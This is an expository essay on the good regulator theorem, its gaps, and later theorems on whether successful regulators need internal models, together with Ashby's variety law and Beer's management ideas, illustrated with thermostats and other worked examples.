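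The proof also relies on a more demanding assumption, written as p(R|S), that the response can depend on the exact state of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof needs the regulator to have perfect information about that state. In the lemma, the regulator must be able to change its response in one state without changing it in the others, which is impossible if its sensor cannot tell those states apart. The entropy version of Ashby's law does not require perfect information, so it gives a limit for a regulator whose sensor supplies 1 bit about eight disturbances, a case the 1970 proof does not cover.

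Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators of a system produce the same distribution of outcomes. Taken literally, this excludes Ashby's first table, in which a regulator can hold the outcome at *a*, *b* or *c* equally well. They said that allowing for several distributions would complicate the proof without affecting it in any essential way, and they were right, because neither the shift of probability nor the choice of a single response requires a unique best distribution. In Ashby's table, for example, each of the three rules that hold the outcome constant is a mapping.

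Finally, p(S) has to exist and stay constant. The regulator's responses therefore cannot change how often each state occurs, so the proof does not cover a regulator that makes some states rarer. Conant and Ashby relaxed the assumption for probabilities that drift on their own. If the drift is slow, the theorem holds over any period in which the probabilities are nearly constant. The best mapping may differ from one period to the next, so the model may have to change with the system.

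The mapping can change in this way even when the table stays the same. For example, a room might end up warm on 50 per cent of days and cold on 30 per cent whatever the heater does, with the heater deciding the other 20 per cent. Heating on those undecided days makes 70 per cent of all days warm and gives the lowest possible entropy, 0.88 bits. In winter, when 50 per cent of days are bound to be cold and 30 per cent bound to be warm, the optimal regulator leaves the heater off on the undecided days. That makes 70 per cent of days cold, again with an entropy of 0.88 bits. Heating would give an even split, which anyone living in the room would prefer, but the entropy would be a full bit.

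### Regulating by error and by cause

The water bath's thermostat responds only after the temperature has changed. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation, because the regulator detects a disturbance through its effect on the system. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself and can act before the effect appears.

A cow uses both methods to regulate its temperature. In the error-controlled reflex, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat once the blood has cooled. But Conant and Ashby wrote that if ice-cold air blows past a cow with a sensitive thermometer in its brain, the temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air and the body starts to respond before the blood has cooled. The error-controlled reflex acts only as a reserve.

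Conant and Ashby concluded that error control was primitive and "demonstrably inferior", since it can never reduce the entropy of outcomes to zero. Conant had demonstrated this in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969), where he described error-controlled regulators as essentially coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of inputs. Ashby knew of the result before its publication. The *Error* index to his journal on ashby.info has an entry for 1968 on "Conant's theorem", that the error-controlled feedback regulator conserves information.

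Suppose that under any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Suppose also that an error-controlled regulator works out each response from earlier outcomes by a fixed rule. Someone with a complete record of the outcomes could then use the rule to reconstruct every response, and identify each disturbance from the response and its outcome. The record therefore determines the whole sequence of disturbances, so its entropy cannot be lower than the entropy of that sequence.

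The regulator can still reduce the harm that disturbances do. Suppose a cold draught blows on the water bath, and each minute there is a 1 per cent chance that it starts or stops. Without a regulator, the water is cold about half the time. An error-controlled heater can work on the assumption that the draught is probably the same as it was a minute ago, so the water is too cold or too warm only in the minute after a change, about one minute in a hundred. The times of these errors still reveal every start and stop, so they carry 0.081 bits of information per minute, exactly the rate at which the draught produces it.

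No error-controlled regulator could do better than that in this case, while a heater with a draught sensor could hold the water steady the whole time. The first heater exploits a constraint, the draught's tendency to persist. If a coin toss each minute decided whether the draught was on or off, there would be no constraint to exploit, and the record of temperatures would contain at least 1 bit per minute under any error-controlled heater.

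Conant and Ashby were right, then, to call error control inferior when judged by entropy. But a cause-controlled regulator needs a sensor and a correct rule for every cause that matters. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a heater working only from conditions outside the house would have to allow for the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the people and pets in the room, the temperature next door and anything else its designer had forgotten. A thermostat in the room responds to the combined effect of all of these, including the forgotten ones. That is a good reason for the cow to keep its error-controlled reflex, and for most heating systems to use only error control.

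*Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* notes that body temperature fluctuates to meet varying energy needs, and reports that Sterling (2004) proposed the term "allostasis" for the mechanisms by which organisms anticipate those needs. This anticipation supports Conant and Ashby's view that higher organisms act on causes as well as errors. The fluctuations, however, count against using the lowest possible entropy as the standard for good regulation, because a body that varies its temperature for a purpose has more entropy than one that never does.

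Conant and Ashby claimed that the theorem applies equally to both methods, since the proof does not specify how information reaches the regulator. They added that modelling is stronger under cause control, where the system and the regulator receive the same input. Under error control, the responses are the system's states passed through the mapping. Their claim that the theorem applies equally is doubtful for a thermostat, because the proof assumes that the regulator knows the state before the outcome is settled. In the three-state example, an error-controlled regulator facing a fresh random state each time would have to respond before it knew the state, and could not get below 0.92 bits.

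### Why the mapping is a homomorphism

The last doubtful word in the title is "model". Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary between models and everything else. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is a clear case, since it shrinks every length to about one hundredth. But a model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map may preserve only which stations connect. Another of their examples is a flow of electrons through conducting sheets that models the underground water of Arizona. They turned to mathematics for something more precise and found almost as many definitions of "isomorphism" as of "model". They admitted that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

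An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations within them. A homomorphism also preserves relations, but it may merge several elements into one, which loses information. For example, sorting the whole numbers into odd and even is a homomorphism for addition. Whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether each number added is odd or even, but we cannot recover 7 from "odd".

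Conant and Ashby wrote the relation between regulator and system as

ρ(i) = h(σ(i))

where i is an input that reaches both, σ(i) is the resulting state of the system and ρ(i) is the regulator's response. The formula requires that one response go with each state, but it allows one response to serve several states. In the three-state example, the simplest regulator has to merge state 3 either with state 1, by playing a, or with state 2, by playing b. An observer who knows only the response cannot always tell which state the system was in. The regulator's "model" has dropped a distinction, and because both responses work in state 3, the choice of which distinction to drop is arbitrary.

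The abstract makes the stronger claim that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". This is true of tables like Ashby's first, where each state needs a different response to hold the outcome constant, so the mapping is one-to-one. It fails when the surroundings absorb some differences, as they do in state 3, or when the regulator has fewer responses than the system has states. With nine states and three responses, for example, at least three states must share the same response.

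Later descriptions generally use the weaker term. Virgo and colleagues describe a model in the 1970 sense as, roughly, something that behaves like a coarse-grained version of what it models. Krippendorff's definition, on the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* page, requires the regulator to be or have a "homomorphic" representation of the system. He calls this a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, which is misleading. The law limits the results a regulator can achieve, while the theorem describes the form that one of the best regulators takes, even when it has far too few responses to keep the outcome steady. A regulator can therefore be a model in this sense and still control the system poorly, and an effective regulator may not be a model if it randomizes its responses unnecessarily.

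Conant and Ashby wrote that a designer need not have built the model explicitly, because it may have developed as the regulator improved. The weak sense of "model" makes this easier to accept. If trial and error or natural selection brings a regulator to the simplest optimum, the regulator will have one fixed response for each state, whether or not anyone thought of these responses as a model.

Conant and Ashby then applied the theorem to the brain. They wrote that there could no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment: "it must". They had limited this claim to regulators that meet the theorem's conditions, but they offered no evidence that the brain reduces the entropy of any outcome to the lowest possible level, or that it never varies its responses unnecessarily. The abstract goes further and says that the brain must learn by forming models. The proof compares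 finished regulators and does not include learning, so a brain could satisfy the theorem with a fixed set of inherited reflexes.

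## What the good regulator proof leaves out, and the theorems built since

Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) gives examples from psychology and robotics of researchers citing the 1970 theorem for more than it proves. Seligman and colleagues (2013) cited it as proof that the brain needs internal models, by which they meant representations for imagining possible futures. Atkeson cited it in a 2020 paper of advice for new robotics students as showing that learning the best policy entails learning a model. Neither claim follows from the proof, which counts any mapping from states to responses as a model, even a set of reflexes.

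The mathematician John Baez tried to reconstruct the theorem in 2016, but he got stuck on the original paper's notation and found no clear statement of its hypotheses and conclusion, so he worked from his own guess at what it meant. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial. The most serious objections likewise accept the proof and dispute what it shows.

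### Four gaps between the proof and its title

The proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to infer it. Conant and Ashby began with a different problem, in which the regulator would have to infer the state from the disturbance. Wentworth points out in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* that they did not mention the change. He adds that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. Most regulators have less information than this. If the state is a string of ten binary digits and the regulator receives only the first five, it can only sort the 1,024 possible states into 32 groups.

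The mapping may also give the same response to every state. Thobani imagines a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole for any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The simplest of the best regulators keeps the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This satisfies the theorem, because a constant is a function of the hole's position, but nobody could learn anything about that position from the putter's angle. Buffering absorbs the whole disturbance here. A defender of the theorem could define "model" to exclude constants, but the golfer would then be a perfect regulator without a model, and the theorem would be false.

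A regulator can also achieve low entropy by reliably producing a bad outcome. Alfred Harwood, in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that takes a room to 350 °F (177 °C) with near certainty, which is excellent regulation by the theorem's standard. In the three-state example from the previous section, the regulator can get x in every state, but can get y only in states 1 and 2. If x is a fire and y a comfortable room, the regulator that always gets x is still the best by that standard, with an entropy of zero, while one that gets y whenever it can is worse, with an entropy of 0.92 bits.

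Thobani offers a more charitable reading, in which the hard part is keeping the outcome within some narrow range, and the choice of range is a matter of preference. This fits an ordinary thermostat, because turning the dial moves the range without changing the mechanism. It does not fit the three-state example, where no regulator can hold the outcome at y. Still, this objection is the easiest to answer, because the mapping from states to responses does not depend on entropy. If each outcome has a value to somebody, the best regulator chooses the response with the most valuable outcome in each state. Picking one response wherever several tie again produces a mapping.

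The last gap, that the mapping need not predict anything, is harder to close. In Ashby's first table, the winning rule answers 1 with β, but contains no record of what would have followed from α or of what D will do next. Thobani thinks the definition lacks prediction. On his account, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent has to be able to use them to guide its behaviour. A good rule need not come from good predictions, because trial and error can also find it, perhaps without any predictions.

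The 1970 set-up does not include time. A commenter on Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objected that its regulator never sees the outcome and that nothing in the set-up persists from one moment to the next, whereas a real thermostat holds a room at the chosen temperature "without modelling or learning anything". Harwood replied that the set-up was a toy model and that he doubted he could find a practical example that avoided all these objections.

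### Copying the source of the disturbance

Within a few years of the good regulator proof, control engineers had a theorem that includes time. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published the internal model principle in 1975 and 1976, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) sets out its assumptions. The system has three parts. The exosystem generates the outside signals, including the disturbances and the target values, and the controller cannot influence it. The plant is the thing under control, such as a room with its heater. The controller receives the error, the difference between the target and the measured output.

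The classical theorem covers linear systems whose rules do not change with time. In a linear system, the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. If a controller drives the error to zero for every signal the exosystem can generate, and still does so when the plant differs slightly from the engineer's description, it must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

Suppose a steady draught takes 2 kilowatts of heat out of a room, and the heater supplies 1 kilowatt for each degree the room is below its target. The room settles two degrees too cold, because a heater that responds only to the present error would shut off if the error disappeared. A controller with an integrator, which adds up past errors, raises the heat until the room reaches its target. The total then stops changing and keeps the heater at 2 kilowatts. The integrator is a copy of the draught in the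 sense that both stay constant when nothing acts on them. If the draught rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period.

The same reasoning explains why a copy is necessary. Once the error is zero, the controller's input is zero, so it has to generate the exact signal that cancels the disturbance itself.

This is compatible with Conant's result that error control cannot reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. A steady draught carries only a limited amount of information, because its strength is the only unknown. The errors in the first minutes reveal that strength, and later readings add no information. Conant's limit matters for draughts that start and stop unpredictably, which no exosystem of this kind can generate.

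"Model" therefore has a much stronger meaning here than in 1970. The controller contains something that changes as the source of the disturbance changes, but it need not contain a copy of the plant. The engineer has to know the plant only well enough to keep the loop stable. Conant and Ashby advised modeling the airport, but under this principle a controller would have to copy whatever generates the snow and the changes in demand.

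The principle also applies to few regulators. Ruffini reports that no equally complete theorem is available for nonlinear systems. Even a household thermostat falls outside the principle, because its heater switches fully on and off, so the temperature rises and falls within a band and the error never settles at zero.

Thobani examines a more abstract version that Wonham published in 2018, which does not require linearity. It makes four assumptions:

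1. The state of the exosystem determines the states of the plant and the controller.
2. While regulation is perfect, the full sequence of controller states reveals which state the exosystem started in.
3. The whole system stays in a target set of good states, or at least approaches it over time.
4. While the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.

Different exosystem states therefore always go with different controller states. If two exosystem states went with the same controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence in both cases, by the fourth assumption. Nobody could then tell from the sequence where the exosystem had started, which contradicts the second assumption.

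The proof of the internal model principle is so short that a reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, thought the theorem simply assumed its conclusion. The writer largely agreed, but found the theorem interesting because of Wonham's claim that working controllers naturally meet its assumptions. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) credits the principle with one real advance over the 1970 theorem, which is that the controller models how the environment changes as well as what state it is in.

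Thobani argues that even this is not enough. His counterexample is a bicycle with a suspension spring, ridden over bumpy ground. The ground under the front wheel is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so different exosystem states correspond to different controller states. When the ground is level, regulation counts as perfect and the spring keeps its length. On Thobani's reading, the spring meets the definition of an internal model, though nobody would say it contains a model of the terrain.

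Thobani's spring example has a weak point. He counts changes in force as the controller's input, so the ground's steady push counts as zero input, although the spring needs that push to keep its length on level ground. An integrator holds its total when its input really is zero. A defender of the principle could insist on that difference, or accept that the spring has a model in the same modest sense as the integrator. Either way, Thobani is right that prediction is not among the formal conditions, and that psychologists who cite the principle usually want a model that predicts.

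### Inferring what the regulator cannot see

Wentworth repairs the 1970 theorem in stages. He first assumes that the regulator observes a variable X that determines the state S but is not identical to it. The proof still works, and the regulator's response is still a function of S, although the regulator sees only X. This removes the objection that a regulator could count as a model by copying its input.

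Usually X leaves some doubt about the state. Wentworth therefore replaces minimal entropy with maximal expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The best action then depends on the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given the observation. Suppose a gardener sees one of four signs in the evening, after which the chance of frost is as follows.

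| Evening sign | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of frost | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Signs A and B give the same posterior, so any response that is optimal after one is optimal after the other. The simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. In general, its response depends on the observation only through the posterior.

Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for minimal entropy. A regulator maximizing expected utility can find the best response to each observation separately, but one minimizing entropy cannot. If two observations are equally likely and a regulator always gets x after one and y after the other, the outcome is certain given either observation, but its overall entropy is 1 bit.

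Harwood supplied the proof in 2025. Suppose the regulator chooses at random between two responses after a certain observation. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a weighted average of the distributions it would get by always choosing one response or always choosing the other. The entropy of an average of two different distributions is greater than the average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed choices must give lower entropy than the random one. The same argument applies to two observations with the same posterior but different responses. Harwood's proof also allows the outcome to depend partly on chance, and it does not need Conant and Ashby's assumption that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

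Both results concern only what the regulator does. If covering the plants costs half of what a frost would destroy, covering them is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeds 50 per cent. The gardener can follow the rule "cover after A, B or C" without thinking about probabilities. The rule is equivalent to one based on a model, but the gardener need not have a model. Both results also allow a constant response, such as always covering the plants if doing so were free.

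Wentworth's final version is meant to show when the model has to exist inside the regulator. Information now arrives in two stages, and the regulator has to remember something about the first until it sees the second. Suppose the gardener sees the evening sign but decides only at midnight, after learning what covering the plants will cost that night. If the cost is always half the possible loss, it is enough to remember "cover" or "do not cover". But suppose that on some nights the cost is 85 per cent of the loss. Covering then pays after A or B but not after C, so the gardener has to remember whether the sign was C, D, or one of A and B. These three cases correspond exactly to the three probabilities of frost, and remembering which of A and B appeared would not help.

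Wentworth states four conditions under which a regulator's memory has to hold posterior probabilities. The regulator makes the best possible decisions. Its information arrives in stages, and it has to keep some of it until it decides. Storing information uses resources, so the regulator keeps as little as it can. The later information can set enough different problems that, for any two different posteriors, at least one problem has different best responses. Under these conditions, the contents of the memory match the posteriors one to one, though the encoding can take any form.

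The argument depends most on the last condition. If there were no need to save storage, the gardener might remember the sign itself, but would still have to remember enough to tell the three probabilities apart. If the cost never varied, the argument would fail, because one bit would be enough. The theorem therefore applies to regulators that have to be ready for many different problems and leaves out those with a single fixed task, including most of Ashby's examples.

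The theorem assumes exactly optimal decisions, and trained neural networks make mistakes. One commenter took the result to mean that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments, which is a plausible extension but not one the theorem proves. A network's memory might merge two posteriors whenever the resulting mistakes were small or rare. Showing how much of the posterior a nearly optimal regulator has to keep would take a further argument.

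### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues drop the requirement that the regulator be the best possible and require only that it succeed. They wanted a theorem that would also cover the many simulated creatures and robots that perform tasks with no apparent model. In their setup, an agent and its environment change together in discrete steps. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds with a new state and a sensor reading, and the reading and the agent's old state determine the agent's new state. The goal is a set of combined states of agent and environment, so the setup can describe a thermostat that regulates a room or an animal that regulates its own temperature.

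In their definition, an agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of combined states of the agent and its environment lies inside the goal set, and the pair never leaves that set after entering it. They call this a regulating set. For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, heating and off, and its room warms by 1 °C a minute when the heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. After each minute, the thermostat switches on if the temperature is 19 °C or below, switches off if it is 21 °C or above, and otherwise stays as it is. The goal is to stay between 19 and 21 °C. Four combined states form a regulating set because the pair cycles through them: heating at 19, heating at 20, off at 21, off at 20, and back to heating at 19. Starting inside the goal set does not guarantee staying there, because a room at 21 °C with the heater on would reach 22 °C.

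An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. In the regulating set, the thermostat heats only at 19 and 20 °C and is off only at 20 and 21 °C, so the observer interprets it as believing that the temperature is 19 or 20 when it is heating, and 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change reasonably. Someone who knew that the temperature was 19 or 20, ran the heater for a minute and then read 21 would conclude that it was 21, which is consistent with the new belief attributed to the thermostat, "20 or 21". That belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but Virgo and colleagues permit this because a reasoner may forget details that the task does not require.

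The theorem of Virgo and colleagues states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently, imply at every step that the goal is satisfied, and are free of contradiction in at least one state of the agent. In this sense every good regulator has a model, with no assumption about simplicity. Virgo and colleagues describe the regulator as having a model, whereas in the 1970 theorem the regulator is itself a model.

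Under the theorem, an observer can interpret an agent as having a model of any environment in which it could regulate, even an imaginary one. The same thermostat could regulate a tank of water that warmed and cooled at the same rate, so an observer could equally interpret it as having beliefs about the tank. The observer also chooses the goal and the regulating set, and a different choice may lead to different beliefs.

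Virgo and colleagues admit that the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always the same: that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay where people want it. They contrast this with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each piece of evidence. They do not provide a measure of how trivial a model is.

The proof mainly redescribes successful regulation as consistent belief. The attributed beliefs are just the regulating set, listed separately for each state of the agent, and Virgo and colleagues call the belief map the regulating set "in disguise". By this definition every regulator has a model, so the theorem cannot distinguish regulators that contain one from those that do not. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer has to begin by building a model. The theorem also covers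 only systems without randomness, and its beliefs specify what is possible without assigning probabilities.

### Information that the regulator shares with the world

Ruffini proposes a definition that an observer could, in principle, test from outside. He treats the world and the regulator as two programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps, while the world produces a string of bits. He judges the regulator by how simple that string becomes. Let L(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. (Ruffini, like most writers on the subject, uses K for this quantity, known as Kolmogorov complexity.) A million zeros have a very small L, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have an L of about a million. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler than it would be with the regulator off, so that the gap Δ is positive:

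Δ = L(output with regulator off) − L(output with regulator on)

In Ruffini's definition, the regulator R contains a model of the world W if knowing R's program shortens the shortest description of W. The number of bits saved, M(W:R), is analogous to mutual information but is defined for two particular programs, so it doesn't require probabilities for the disturbances.

His main theorem concerns an observer who sees the regulated output x and asks which pair of programs produced it. Before seeing the output, the observer halves the probability of a pair for every extra bit in its joint description. Afterwards, the probability of any particular pair satisfies

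P(W, R | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the pair. The proof combines two facts. A simple output makes long joint descriptions improbable. But the world's program must be about as long as the unregulated output is complex, because it can print that output without help. Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes pairs with little shared information exponentially unlikely, so a successful regulator very probably contains a model.

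The inequality is correct, but this conclusion does not follow. Ruffini mentions a sharper bound with an extra factor of 2^(−L(R)) but drops the factor for simplicity. A regulator cannot share more bits with the world than its own program contains, so M(W:R) is at most about L(R), and the extra factor cancels any advantage from sharing. The sharper bound therefore limits every pair to about 2^(−Δ), whether or not the two programs have anything in common.

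A machine prints 1,000 random bits if left alone, but only zeros while someone holds down a button. One regulator holds down the button. Another contains a copy of the same 1,000 bits and cancels them one by one. Both leave a string of zeros, so Δ is nearly 1,000 for both. The first regulator shares almost no information with the machine, while the second shares 1,000 bits. But the joint description of machine and regulator is a little over 1,000 bits long in both cases, since the random bits have to appear in it once. The observer therefore has no reason to prefer the second pair. Ruffini is right that each extra shared bit doubles the odds when the programs in two pairs have the same separate lengths, but these two regulators differ greatly in length.

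His definition is still useful because it applies to a single run and covers the on-off thermostat, which the internal model principle leaves out. Nobody can compute L exactly, but Ruffini suggests recording the outcome with the regulator on and off, compressing both recordings with the same standard program, and comparing the compressed lengths. This measures how much the regulator simplifies the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the outcome is good, since a room that stays at 177 °C gives as compressible a record as one that stays at 20 °C.

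### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt (2025), in *General Agents Need World Models*, consider agents that can pursue many goals rather than one. Their agent follows a rule that takes a goal and the current state and returns an action. The environment is a fully observed Markov process, so the agent sees the whole state, and the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. Richens and colleagues prove that if such an agent performs well enough over a sufficiently varied set of goals, its rule encodes a predictive model of the environment.

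An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and that before it starts, an agent has to choose between two goals: getting at least k openings in 100 pulls, or getting fewer than k. A competent agent chooses the first goal when k is small and the second when k is large. If it switches at about 30, the door must open on roughly 30 per cent of pulls. By offering the agent similar choices about other states and actions, an observer could reconstruct how the whole environment behaves.

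This meets Thobani's demand for prediction better than the other theorems do, because the chance of each next state is a prediction that the observer can check. The information is in the agent's choices, but the theorem does not show that the agent consults any such prediction when it makes them. As with Wentworth's gardener, the conclusion depends on the variety of the problems, so the theorem does not cover a thermostat with one goal.

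Even a complete model of this kind is limited in what it can predict. In his commentary on the 1970 paper, Crutchfield gives chaotic dynamics as one reason prediction and design are inherently difficult. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until forecasts fail, even for someone who knows the rules exactly. A regulator that observes and corrects often can manage with short forecasts, so the ability to predict far ahead would be too strict a test of whether it has a model.

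### Which objections the theorems meet

The last four columns below show which objections to the 1970 proof each theorem addresses. "Limited sight" means the theorem covers regulators that cannot see the whole state. "Constant response" means it excludes a regulator that always does the same thing. "Bad outcome" means its standard of success excludes a reliably bad result. "Prediction" means its model has to predict something.

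| Theorem | What "model" means | Limited sight | Constant response | Bad outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | a mapping from states to responses | no | no | no | no |
| Internal model principle | a copy of the source of outside signals | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Wentworth, one observation | a response that depends only on the posterior | yes | no | yes | no |
| Harwood | the same, with minimal entropy | yes | no | no | no |
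| Wentworth, two stages | a memory that matches the posteriors | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Virgo and colleagues | beliefs that an observer can attribute | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Ruffini | bits that regulator and world share | yes | partly | no | no |
| Richens and colleagues | chances of each next state, encoded in the agent's choices | no | yes | yes | yes |

The entries are marked "partly" for different reasons. The copy in the internal model principle generates the disturbance's future course, but the formal conditions of the principle's abstract version may also admit Thobani's spring. Wentworth's gardener has to remember the chance of a frost, which is a prediction, but in general the posterior may concern only the present state. The beliefs in Virgo and colleagues' theorem predict which states can come next, though the prediction is the observer's. Ruffini's comparison excludes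 the golfer, whose ball goes into the hole whatever the putter does, but admits a regulator that only holds down a button.

The theorems that exclude constant responses do so by assuming a task that no constant response could perform. In these tasks, the outside signal varies, the cost of acting changes from night to night, or the agent has to pursue many goals. Whether a regulator needs a model therefore depends on the demands of the task as well as on how good the regulator is, and a regulator can sometimes change those demands by acting on its surroundings.

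## Shrinking the environment and whether it gets round the limit

A designer can also use the law in reverse, by fixing the standard of regulation first and then working out how many responses the regulator needs. Outcomes can stay inside the goal set only if they have no more variety than it does. Let g now be the variety of the goal set in bits, so that eight acceptable outcomes make g equal to 3. Putting g in place of V(E) in the law with buffering, and rearranging, gives

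V(R) ≥ V(D) − K − g

Buffering absorbs some of the variety in the disturbances, tolerance lets some through, and the regulator's responses have to counter the rest.

### The variety budget

Suppose a regulator faces 20 bits of disturbance, or 1,048,576 distinguishable events. The surroundings absorb 12 bits, so the events fall into 256 groups of 4,096, and all the events in a group have the same effect. The goal set contains eight outcomes, or 3 bits. The regulator then needs at least 20 − 12 − 3 = 5 bits, or 32 distinct responses. If the events are equally likely, it also needs at least 5 bits of information about which event has occurred.

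A regulator with only eight responses, or 3 bits, is 2 bits short. Its designer can close the gap in four ways.

| Change | In the water bath | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responses | more heater settings | 8 responses | 32 responses |
| More buffering | thicker insulation | 4,096 events per effect | 16,384 events per effect |
| A looser goal | a wider range of temperatures | 8 acceptable outcomes | 32 acceptable outcomes |
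| Fewer disturbances | a shut window | 1,048,576 events | 262,144 events |

The designer can also mix them, for example by doubling the responses and doubling the number of acceptable outcomes.

Cutting the disturbances by three quarters of a million events is often less work than it looks, because the events are usually combinations of a few conditions. If there are twenty independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the window is open and whether the room next door is heated, holding any one of them constant halves the number of combinations. Holding two constant removes 786,432. Removing events one by one is much less effective, since striking out the thousand most troublesome would still leave 19.999 of the original 20 bits.

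Those two conditions must affect the outcome. Suppose twelve of the twenty make no difference to the water's temperature and so account for the 12 bits of buffering. Fixing two of those twelve lowers both V(D) and K by 2 bits, so the regulator is no better off. A designer who wants to simplify the surroundings therefore needs some idea of which conditions matter.

Whether a barrier cuts disturbances or adds buffering depends on which disturbances the designer counts. A lid on the water bath keeps draughts off the water. It adds to K if the designer counts every draught in the room as a disturbance, and it reduces V(D) if the designer counts only draughts that touch the water. Both methods give the same answer, as long as the designer doesn't count the lid twice.

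Loosening the goal is often the easiest change. Chin and colleagues treat the ability to reset goals as part of control, and describe a delivery company that finds a road closed by bad weather. It can send the goods another way, which uses a response it already has, or it can delay or cancel the delivery, which means accepting an outcome it would earlier have counted as a failure. They also mention a shepherd who can move a herd with a dog without controlling each sheep. His goal concerns only where the herd is, so he can tolerate most differences in how the sheep are arranged. If a goal is loosened far enough, nothing is being regulated. In the worked example, a regulator that accepted all 256 effects would need only one response.

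Buffering can also account for most of the reduction in variety. The Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. It can cope with a complex environment because these blind movements normally bring it somewhere favourable. The site uses the example to reject the common version of the law that leaves out the buffering term K, since variety can fall without a regulator reducing it.

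### Building a stronger regulator

In the last two chapters of his 1956 book, Ashby argued that a designer with few responses can still build a regulator with greater capacity than his own. Making a regulator means selecting one mechanism from many possible ones. Ashby regarded this selection as regulation too, because the maker has to reach the wanted machine and avoid the others. Every regulator therefore comes either from another regulator or from natural selection.

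Ashby illustrates this with a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering the temperature, or 1 bit, so the owner would have to make 36,500 choices to do the job himself. If he can instead make a thermostat using, say, 1,000 bits of selection, it will supply all 36,500 bits of correction, an amplification of about 36 times. In its first ten days, the thermostat supplies as many bits as it took to make.

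The same thing happens in the small table with three disturbances and three responses. There are 27 possible rules for answering the disturbances, so choosing the right one takes 4.75 bits. The regulator then selects one response out of three for each disturbance, which is 1.58 bits. After three disturbances it has made as much selection as it took to specify the rule, and any selection after that is a gain.

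Ashby compared the law of requisite variety to the conservation of energy, which rules out any direct amplification of power. A crane driver can still lift heavy loads because his hand only directs energy that comes from coal or oil. Ashby called this supplementation. In another of his examples, the mains voltage fluctuates hundreds of times a second, far too fast for the owner of an apparatus to correct by hand. The owner picks a mains stabiliser from a manufacturer's catalogue that also lists a television set and a frequency changer. This one choice out of three gives him a year of steady voltage because the manufacturer did the rest of the selecting.

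A regulator can also supplement its capacity from its surroundings. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may be unable to work all the controls by hand, but they may be able to build and maintain air conditioners. Each conditioner then takes readings from its own room, so this information never has to pass through the men. A doctor who keeps the men healthy could claim to be a regulator at a third level.

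Even with amplification, therefore, the conditioners together must still have as many responses and as much information as the rooms require, but twenty men no longer have to supply it all. The gain also depends on repetition. Ashby acknowledged that the thermostat's maker uses the fact that the year's disturbances repeat. If every cold draught called for a new kind of response, the owner would have to redesign the thermostat each time and would gain nothing.

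Ashby thought the higher animals had long used this method. Genes have a limited capacity to specify responses, but they can specify a brain that learns, and the environment then supplies much of what the adult knows how to do. He asked whether people might similarly build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

Ashby's arithmetic applies to barriers as well as to thermostats. Choosing a lid for a water bath takes a few bits of selection, once. The lid then keeps off draughts all year, so nothing has to respond to them.

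### Beer's attenuators and amplifiers

The British operations research theorist Stafford Beer treated balancing variety as part of management. In books such as *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), he applied Ashby's measure to organisations, whose managers always face more variety than they can handle. He used the term "attenuator" for anything that reduces the variety reaching a manager, and "amplifier" for anything that increases the variety a manager can use in response. One of his principles was that the varieties of management, operations and environment tend to become equal in any case, so designers should make this happen with as little harm and expense as possible. For example, a manager who can deal with ten complaints a day will deal with only ten out of a hundred, whether a clerk settles the rest or they pile up unread.

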